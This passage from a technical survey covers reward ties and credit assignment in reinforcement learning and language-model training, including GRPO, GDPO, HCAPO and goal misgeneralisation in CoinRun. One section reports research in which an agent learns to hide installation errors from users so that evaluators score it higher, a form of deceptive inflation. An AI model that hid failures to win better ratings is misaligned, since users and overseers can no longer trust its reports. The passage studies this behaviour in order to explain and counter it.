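In latent self-prediction, the network predicts its own next feature vector instead of the next image. A predictor g takes the current features and the action, and training reduces

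‖g(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

Self-prediction favors features that help predict later features. It can therefore filter out unpredictable noise, such as a background that flickers at random, because the background's current state gives no information about its next one. But it can keep predictable distractions, such as a video that plays in order, because features that store the current frame help predict features that store the next.

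Training a network to predict its own next features does little to keep apart outcomes that end an episode. When an episode ends with an apple or a treasure, no features follow, so the network has nothing to predict from that outcome. The outcome's features do serve as the target for the prediction made one step earlier, but most designs hold the target fixed during an update, so the prediction error does not train those features.

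Constant features again give an error of zero. Holding the target fixed makes collapse to constant features less likely, but the features can still gradually lose dimensions. *R2R2* (2026) reports such a loss in TD7, an agent that uses self-prediction. The effective rank of TD7's features fell during training on a simulated humanoid running task with 20 updates per environment step. The paper's penalty on features that duplicate one another kept the rank higher. This benefit disappeared when the method first shifted each feature to average zero, a common step in similar methods. The penalty also raised the rank of SimbaV2, an agent that already uses a lot of normalisation.

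This task and update rate were chosen to make the effect easy to see, so it may be smaller in other settings. Penalising duplicate features also does not determine which differences the network keeps. Features that describe several unrelated parts of the background would avoid the penalty.

Agents often combine self-prediction with reward prediction, which requires features that predict both the reward and what comes next. An encoder can meet this requirement and still merge the states that bisimulation merges, so a final apple and a final treasure with equal rewards can share the same features.

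### Comparing the objectives

A more direct way to keep two outcomes apart is to train the features to predict something that differs between them. In credit assignment, this can be the earlier action, because collecting the treasure shows that the agent took the key, while collecting an apple doesn't show whether it did. If the hindsight model's error also trained the outcome features, it would separate the features of the apple and the treasure even when their rewards are equal. ESPER requires its clusters to predict actions for a similar reason. However, training on this error also favours features that record whether the agent had the key when it collected each apple, which brings back the extra variance of a label that is too detailed.

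The table compares the objectives for outcomes that pay the same reward.

| Objective | Differences it protects | Differences it can lose | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | None | Everything except the reward | Leftover differences can vanish with weight decay or long training |
| Value prediction | Those that change the expected return | Those that leave the return the same | Features can collapse while rewards are rare |
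| Bisimulation | Those that change later rewards | Those between final outcomes | Features can collapse while rewards are rare, and small distances are hard to learn |
| Successor features with a chosen φ | All those in φ | Anything the designer left out | The designer has to know what matters |
| Successor features with a learned φ | Those that affect a reward or value used in training | Those that affect none of them | Training needs a safeguard against constant features |
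| Reconstruction | Those that change many pixels | Small objects | Background detail takes up space |
| Contrastive learning | Those that help to identify an image | Those the alterations hide or the background makes unnecessary | Results depend on the choice of alterations and comparison images |
| Latent self-prediction | Those that help to predict later features | Random detail and differences between final outcomes | Features can collapse, and predictable distractions remain |

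## Equal scores in the training of language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but in much of its reinforcement learning, the whole response gets a single score. The score may come from a program that checks the final answer, from another model, or from a person. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for learning from these scores, compares each response only with a small group of other responses to the same prompt. If they all have the same score, GRPO has no other information to distinguish them.

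### How GRPO compares responses

An actor-critic method would need a value function, which for a language model could mean a second network as large as the first. GRPO uses the average score of a group instead:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. Each response receives a reward.
3. The learner calculates a group-relative advantage for each response, (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
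4. Training makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on the size of each change.

Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Every token of the correct response gets an advantage of 1.5, whether or not that token helped.

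### When every response gets the same score

If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the update. Many designers add a separate penalty for moving away from the original model, and only this penalty can still affect the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 190 maths problems that a small model had answered either always correctly or always wrongly in 512 attempts. On these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

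Groups in which every answer gets the same score are common when a problem is very hard or very easy for the model. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer, and at 99% the same share contain no wrong answer. At 50%, almost every group contains both correct and wrong answers.

If the designer cares only about the final answer, 16 wrong answers contain no evidence about which one to imitate. The tie then mainly wastes the computing time spent writing them. It does more damage when some of the wrong answers were close to correct, because the learner discards that difference.

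*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for tied groups. DAPO discards them and samples new ones, while GRESO predicts which prompts will give a tie and skips them. *LEEPS* (2026) likewise tries to choose prompts that will give mixed results, without generating extra responses to find them. These methods save computing time or fill each update with useful groups, but they don't use the ties for training. Resampling can also take a lot of computation. At a 1% success rate, the model has to generate about 108 responses, on average, to get one mixed group of 16.

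Other methods try to learn from the tied group itself:

- RL-ZVP gives tokens non-zero advantages based on how uncertain the model was when it chose them.
- *BV-Blend* (2026) brings in a baseline from the past. If a model used to solve a problem a quarter of the time and now solves it in every attempt, a comparison with its history gives 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 instead of 0.
- *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the correct answer to a group of wrong ones, for questions with two possible answers. This creates a contrast, but it requires a known answer and trains the model on a response it did not write.

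### Rewards for partial progress

A designer can also score something besides the final answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. One of its questions asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. The agent has to identify the monarch, then his father, then the dynasty. If only the final answer is scored, an agent that finds evidence for two of these steps and one that finds none can both answer wrongly and score 0.

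Researchers built 14,000 training questions with a record of the passages needed for each step, so they could measure the share of the evidence each search found. They tried two ways to use this measure. The first adds a bonus to the score of the whole response. The second leaves that score alone and gives credit only to the tokens of the search query that found new evidence, compared with searches at the same point in other attempts.

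With the first way, a small bonus can produce advantages as large as a correct answer would when the answers in a group tie. Suppose five attempts all fail, but one finds a third of the evidence and the bonus is a quarter of the share found. The rewards are 0.083, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the first attempt an advantage of 1.79 and each of the others −0.45. The advantages would be the same if the first attempt had been fully correct and the others had failed. They would also be the same if the bonus were ten times smaller, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would shrink by the same factor.

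Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, using five attempts per question, and tested it on 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. The scores below measure word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
| Evidence bonus added to the response's score | 52.64 |
| Evidence credit on the search query | 54.34 |
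| The same credit, only in groups with tied answers | 52.07 |
| The same credit, only in groups without ties | 54.02 |
| The same credit, shuffled between attempts | 52.22 |

The credit helped mostly in groups whose answer scores differed, though this comparison is imperfect because restricting the credit to one type of group also reduces its total amount. One reason for the difference may be that groups with tied answer scores often tie on progress too. In a sample of 768 groups from short training runs, 332 had equal answer scores. A stricter version of the evidence measure, which also requires the earlier steps, separated only 63 of these, and a simpler check for the correct answer in the retrieved text separated 49.

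After training, the agent found 32% of the required evidence on a separate set of questions, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on answers alone. It did not consistently answer better than that agent when both had the same amount of evidence. The reward, which measured search, seems to have taught the agent to search. The results cover one model size, and Huang and colleagues used the same benchmarks to guide development.

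### Adding several rewards first

The second kind of tie appears when responses differ on several rewards and the learner adds them up. Suppose a response gets one point for being correct and one for being short. If a model writes two responses with totals of 0 and 1, subtracting the average (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.71) gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2 instead, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages, so a response that meets both goals gets no more reinforcement than one that meets a single goal.

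The example comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, there are six possible pairs of total rewards, ignoring order, but GRPO turns them into only two pairs of advantages. The paper's alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), calculates a group-relative advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages. If one response fails on both rewards and the other succeeds on both, each reward contributes ±0.71, and the total advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then rescales the total advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

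This example loses information in two ways. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between totals of 1 and 2. Adding the rewards removes the difference between a correct long answer and a wrong short one, which both get 1. The next group shows how GDPO handles the second problem, before the batch rescaling.

| Response | Correct | Short | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
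|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats A, B and C alike. GDPO ranks A higher because A was the only correct response, while two were short. A designer might want this result, since correctness probably matters more than length. But GDPO is given no information about which goal matters more. If one response had been short and two correct, it would have ranked the short, wrong one higher.

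### What separate normalisation prefers

Within a group, GDPO still takes a weighted sum of the rewards, and each reward's weight is 1 divided by its standard deviation. In the table, the weights are 2 for correctness and 1.73 for length. A yes-or-no reward varies least when nearly all responses fail or nearly all succeed, so GDPO gives extra weight to rare failures as well as rare successes.

If eight of the 16 responses in a group are correct, and all are short except one of the correct ones, GDPO weights correctness by 1.94 and length by 4. The long correct response gets an advantage of −2.78 and each short wrong one gets −0.72, whereas GRPO would have tied them. A designer who gave both goals equal weight did not ask for either response to rank above the other, and one who cares mainly about correctness would want the long correct response to rank higher.

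GDPO also leaves some ties. If a group has two responses, one correct but long and the other wrong but short, their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71 for correctness, and −0.71 and +0.71 for length, so both totals are 0. GDPO separates these responses only if the group also contains another kind of response. The conference summary of *GDPO* uses nearly the same pair as an example of responses that GRPO fails to distinguish.

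If two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response in a group, one rises exactly as much as the other falls, so their normalised values cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses that all total 1, for instance with correctness scores of 1, 1 and 0 and length scores of 0, 0 and 1. They state that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, but by their own formula all three advantages are 0. With three or more rewards, a group whose totals are all equal can get non-zero advantages.

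*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, raises a more serious objection to normalising each reward separately. The normalised rewards are still added together at the end, so if safety is one of five, an unsafe response can still get a positive advantage by doing well on the other four.

### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first, a model learns to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format. Over five runs, GDPO raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 1.7 points and correct formatting by 0.6.

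GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never learned the format and scored 0% on it. More distinct advantages are therefore not enough. In this task the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so part of GDPO's benefit may come from putting the two on the same scale rather than from separating ties.

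In the second task, models solve maths problems and can earn one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
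| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

The three models lost less accuracy when trained with GDPO than with GRPO, but all were still less accurate than before training. Each model was tested on five sets of problems, and in all 15 comparisons it gave fewer overlong responses after GDPO than after GRPO. Accuracy was higher with GDPO in ten comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. That pattern fits the extra weight GDPO gives to rare violations of the length limit, although Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

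Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, so the length reward was then given only for correct answers, which had a larger effect on accuracy. A short wrong answer now gets 0 in total, a long correct one gets 1 and a short correct one gets 2, so the first two no longer tie. With this change, the AIME accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its score before training, with 12.3% of responses over the length limit. GDPO still had an advantage without the tie, since GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of responses over the limit.

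In the third task, writing code, models trained with GDPO on two rewards passed more tests on all four benchmarks than models trained with GRPO. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two groups of models passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models' code had fewer errors.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares normalising rewards separately before adding them with adding them first, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all else equal. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then drifted down when the rewards were added first. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of training logs, none of four versions of separate normalisation beat a single score that rewarded other qualities only when the answer was correct. One version ran out of memory and another was unstable, so not all of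 these failures are evidence against the idea. According to both sources, the choice of what to normalise can change the result. *What Broke & Why* also recommends the same fix as in the maths experiment, which is to make minor rewards conditional on correctness.

### Training on one group of criteria at a time

Rubric rewards produce the same kind of tie on a larger scale. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and the usual reward is the weighted share of its criteria that a response meets. A response can therefore make up the points it loses for a poor decision by including an easy reminder, as in the medical example from the second section.

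In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort the checklist's criteria into five classes (accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality) and train on one class at a time instead of using a fixed sum over the whole checklist. While the model trains on accuracy, a high completeness score cannot make up for a mistake.

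Models of four sizes were trained on 4,000 examples from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by experts, and tested on another 1,000. Both methods used the same number of updates.

| Model size | One combined score | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

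The averages cover five runs, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the largest standard error, 0.18 and 1.67 points, so the precision of these gains is unclear.

Lan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variance of the rewards, arguing that lower variance weakens the learning signal. An average over several classes varies less than each class does, unless the classes rise and fall together. In their test, the variance within a group of 16 responses was 0.10 for the combined score and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate classes. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a uniform reduction in spread. Lower variance could still matter if the judge makes random errors, since the real differences between responses would then be small compared with the errors.

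The method also has to sum the scores for the criteria within each class, so two equally weighted accuracy criteria still count the same, however different their consequences. The order of the classes affects the result, so Lan and colleagues added a search for a good order. The designer now needs a schedule for the classes instead of weights.

### When the judge cannot see the difference

When a grader gives two different responses the same score, no calculation on the scores can recover the difference. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. One response divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. Another crosses out the two sixes and also gets 1/4. A program that checks only the final answer gives both a reward of 1, so GRPO reinforces both methods equally.

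Other problems can break this tie, because crossing out digits fails on most fractions and so earns less reward overall than division. If the faulty method gives the right answer throughout training, however, the designer needs a judge that also checks the reasoning. Even then, responses that differ only in ways the judge overlooks will get equal scores.

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's comparisons. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when people see only part of what an agent did. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. If the log shows no error, the user cannot tell whether the agent hid one.

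In a made-up example, a successful installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2, because the user doesn't know to fix it. Installation succeeds half the time. An evaluator who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, and so gives a clean log a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.

| Agent's behaviour | Average worth | Average score |
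|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 0 | −0.15 |
| Hides errors | −0.5 | 0.7 |

Training on these scores favours hiding errors, even though hiding them is worse for the user. The evaluator gives a real success and a hidden failure the same score because they look the same. If it knew that the agent hid every error, it would give a clean log 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, the correct average. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy disappears for an ideal evaluator who knows exactly how the agent behaves, but they call that case unrealistic.

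Lang and colleagues also proved that when the state alone determines what a person sees, a policy that is best by the inferred scores but not truly best must do at least one of two things. It makes people overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would (deceptive inflation), or it gives up some true reward to look better (overjustification). An agent that fills the log with unnecessary detail to reassure the user is overjustifying. The proof assumes that people choose between responses according to a simple formula, but Lang and colleagues expect real judgments to cause problems at least as bad.

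One possible remedy is to interpret feedback based on what the evaluator believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the learning algorithm accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could assign the approval to grasping.

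Their theory describes an outcome by a list of features, each with an unknown reward, and treats a person's score as the sum of those rewards weighted by how strongly the person believes each feature is present. Suppose an evaluator cannot see whether an agent reached a diamond or a ghost, considers them equally likely, and gives a score of 0. The learner can conclude only that

½ × reward(diamond) + ½ × reward(ghost) = 0

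The rewards for the diamond and the ghost could be 1 and −1, −1 and 1, or both 0. More comparisons of the same blurred view would not narrow this down, but if one clear view of a diamond has a score of 1, the ghost's reward must be −1. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations cover enough different combinations of features.

The learner has to know what people believe, which is hard to specify. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large pretrained model could stand in for human concepts, but they present this as a proposal for future experiments.

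### Bonuses for unusual responses

The learner can also break ties by adding a bonus for responses whose feature vectors, computed by a learned encoder, are far from those of the other responses in the group. These bonuses usually differ even when all the responses get the same score.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives the mathematics for any diversity bonus. If accuracy is weighted by δ and diversity by 1 − δ, the reward variance in a group with tied accuracy is (1 − δ)² times the variance of the diversity scores. This is positive whenever the diversity scores differ, so tied accuracy no longer stops the updates.

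But a non-zero update may not be useful. Suppose three responses are all wrong, two are nearly identical, and their diversity scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15, so it reinforces the unusual mistake. If all three are correct, the advantages stay the same, and training makes two correct responses less likely because they resemble each other. As with the search agents' evidence bonus, the weight δ cancels out, so making the bonus smaller does not limit the effect.

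When a subjective question has several good answers, the designer may want to encourage unusual responses. For a maths problem, it would be safer to give the bonus only to correct answers and to add it after normalisation, so that a small weight keeps it small.

As in the previous section, the choice of encoder matters because the distance between vectors can distinguish texts with equal scores only by the differences that the encoder keeps. An encoder trained to recognise the topic of a text may give nearly the same vector to a valid proof and one with a missing minus sign. An encoder that is sensitive to wording may lead to a large bonus for a paraphrase.

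### Hindsight credit for language agents

The remaining tie is between steps within one response. GRPO gives every step of a successful attempt the same advantage, including detours. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapted the hindsight ratio to this problem in a method called HCAPO. Instead of training a separate hindsight model, they use the language model itself:

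1. The agent finishes an attempt.
2. The method adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and calculates how probable the model now finds each action the agent took.
3. It divides each action's probability by the average over the attempt and limits the result to a fixed range.
4. It multiplies this ratio by the final reward, normalises it within the group, and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it sets negative hindsight credit to zero.

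If three actions get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, HCAPO divides each by their average, 0.6, to get ratios of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The original hindsight ratio instead divides by the policy's own probability for the action. An action the agent was certain to take has an original ratio of 1, because success reveals nothing new about it, but with an average of 0.6, HCAPO gives it 1.67. A clever action whose probability rises from 1% to 10% has an original ratio of 10, but HCAPO gives it 0.17 before applying the limits. HCAPO therefore measures how natural an action looks once the model has been given the outcome, rather than how much the action contributed.

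Tan and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
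| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

HCAPO's improvement over GRPO is large, but its lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues copied the results for the other methods from earlier papers rather than rerunning them, though they used the same settings. In WebShop, HCAPO's attempts shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, which suggests that the agent learned to leave out some unnecessary steps. The hindsight calculation took about 8% of the training time.

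HCAPO can distinguish steps in a group where every attempt succeeds, even though the ordinary advantages are all 0. It cannot help when every attempt fails with a reward of 0, because any ratio multiplied by 0 is 0. Tan and colleagues also note that a small model may judge its past actions poorly, and that a prompt containing the outcome differs from what the model sees when it acts.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average information a token can give about the final reward cannot exceed the model's uncertainty when it chose the token. If the model gave one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, that limit is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even choice between two. The paper's method, HAPO, therefore makes the advantage larger for uncertain tokens and smaller for predictable ones, without estimating hindsight probabilities.

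In their tests, training only on predictable tokens from correct responses took 5.5 times as many steps as training only on uncertain ones to reach the same accuracy. But uncertainty indicates only where credit could belong. A model may be uncertain between two equally good words, and HAPO gives that choice extra weight too. HAPO also scales an advantage that GRPO has already calculated, so if all the responses get the same score, every token's advantage is still 0.

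## Ties the designer did not intend, and ties that later break

Some ties go unnoticed during training because the agent behaves as the designer wants. They matter only when the surroundings change, when somebody looks at what the agent damaged, or when an outcome gains or loses worth. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

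### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

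An agent that runs to the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved right and jumped at random. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

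In ordinary levels, going right also leads to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to separate the two. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But its critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to those values. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different goals from the same rewards, and neither had learned the goal the designer intended.

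### Why the training rewards cannot settle the goal

Let R_coin give 10 for touching the coin and R_end give 10 for reaching the end of the level. At every step of every training level,

R_coin(s, a) = R_end(s, a)

A designer who wants the coin and a designer who wants the end of the level would therefore produce the same training data. Any method that learns only from that data must give both designers the same agent, or the same distribution over agents if the method involves chance. Once the coin moves, at least one designer has the wrong agent. A larger network or more levels of the same kind might change which designer has the wrong agent, but could not satisfy both.

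An apple and a treasure bring the same reward but are separate events, so a designer could reward them differently. In the CoinRun training levels, touching the coin and reaching the end are the same event, so any reward for one is also a reward for the other. The designer here cares which goal the agent pursues, so the argument that ties are harmless when the designer is indifferent does not apply.

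Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that the data rule out some reward functions but leave several possible. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Langosco and colleagues distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that exists only because the agent has not been in a situation where the candidate goals require different actions.

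Until it does, the choice depends on the network and training method. In one of their mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the training data gave no reason to prefer colour over shape. When the researchers replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time.

### Adding levels that separate the goals

The simplest remedy is to move the coin in some of the training levels. In the CoinRun experiment, moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation, and moving it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins in the rest of it too. The maze experiment, where the goal was cheese in the top right corner, required more variation. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could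 appear across quite a large region.

A few separating levels may not be enough, because an agent loses little reward by failing them. If 2% of levels separate the goals and the agent misses the coin in all of those, it still gets 98% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best. If the share of separating levels is at most ε, the policies that training could find include one that pursues the wrong goal perfectly after training. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is consistent with the success at 2% in CoinRun.

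They propose choosing training levels by regret, the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will pick the second kind, however rare it is. They prove that if the agent's worst regret is within ε of the lowest possible, the agent loses at most ε under any mixture of the available levels.

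They tested this in three grid-world tasks. When levels were drawn at random, agents needed about 10% of them to be separating levels in two tasks and 1% in the third. Most of the methods that chose levels by regret needed fewer. The strongest method edited levels to create similar ones and used the exact best return for each level. It worked at every nonzero share they tested, the smallest being one level in 100,000.

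Outside a toy problem, the exact best return is usually unknown. When the same method had to estimate it from the highest return the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than choosing levels at random in the most complex task. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate of the best return is too low, and so is the estimated regret. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, because that reward separates the goals and choosing levels by regret only makes the agent encounter it more often.

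### Whether the agent's features include the coin

If the agent's features still recorded the coin, a detector could use them to identify when the coin was in an unusual place. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next action. In one version, the agent asked when the feature vector in its second-to-last layer looked unusual compared with training. They found no link between these requests and the coin's appearance in the middle of the level. Asking at random worked about as well. Asking when the agent was unsure which action to take worked worse than asking at random, because the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall.

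Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask. The helpers were meant to measure how much better the requests could be, not to be practical methods. One received the game image, and had the agent ask at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's features, and had the agent ask at 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, often near ledges.

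They conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. That would fit the tendency of last-layer features to lose information the training target does not require. But the evidence is indirect. Coins were often on ledges, so the second helper could do very well without detecting the coin, even if the features recorded it. Training a classifier to find the coin from the same features would be a more direct test.

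### Learning several explanations and asking which is right

Another approach is to train a network to find several goals that fit the data, then ask a person to choose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method of this kind for classifiers, called DivDis. Suppose that in the training photos every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can label them all correctly by looking at either the animal or the background. DivDis tries to learn both rules:

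1. A shared encoder feeds two or more output heads, and each head learns to label the training photos correctly.
2. The heads also label new photos that have no correct labels attached, such as cows on sand. Training pushes their answers there to be statistically independent.
3. A person labels a few of the new photos on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the most accurate head.

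The second step reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. If "cow" and "camel" are equally common answers, two heads share 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because either answer determines the other. Heads that always disagree could both be using the background, with one reversing its answer. Independent heads share 0 bits, so they are more likely to use different features.

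Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photos of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background always matched the type of bird in training. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method scored lowest. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained independently. Using labels to choose the better of those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to rely on the bird.

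Later tests showed that DivDis depends heavily on its unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with D-BAT, which trains a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible. DivDis worked best when the two cues were unrelated in the new data, and D-BAT when they pointed in opposite directions. Outside those conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Learning more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

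Benoit and colleagues assumed that the person always picks the best hypothesis, so these losses came from failing to learn a good one. When the two cues coincide in the unlabelled data too, both methods do no better than chance, for the same reason that adding ordinary CoinRun levels does not help.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward, and ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at an example image for each. After another 100,000 steps of training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

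Both did better than the standard agent's 59.13%, but the standard agent had no extra practice in the new levels, so some of the gain may not come from having the right goal. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check it. If the account is right, the learned hypotheses separated the coin and the end of the level into two goals, and one answer from a person determined which to pursue. Averaging the candidates avoids the need for that answer only if the agent can pursue both goals in the same level.

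### Damage that the reward leaves out

In the vase example, a designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but could not list everything else the robot might damage. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer chooses n auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task, and the agent learns an action value Qᵢ for each. The new reward is

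R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, λ is 0.1, and doing nothing has an auxiliary value of 10. An ordinary step, which the robot can easily reverse, has a value of 9.8, and breaking the vase has a value of 4. The penalties are then 0.02 for the step and 0.6 for breaking the vase. Saving two steps on the direct path gains about 0.02 in discounted reward, so that path is no longer worth taking. But if breaking the vase did not change the auxiliary value, there would be no penalty for it.

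AUP first worked in small grid worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and said that measures of this kind needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing, and the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking near it.

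Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a learned encoder to supply the auxiliary reward:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An encoder learns, by reconstruction, to compress each view into a single number.
3. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and the agent spends a million steps learning its action values.
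4. The agent trains on the real task for another 3.9 million steps, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

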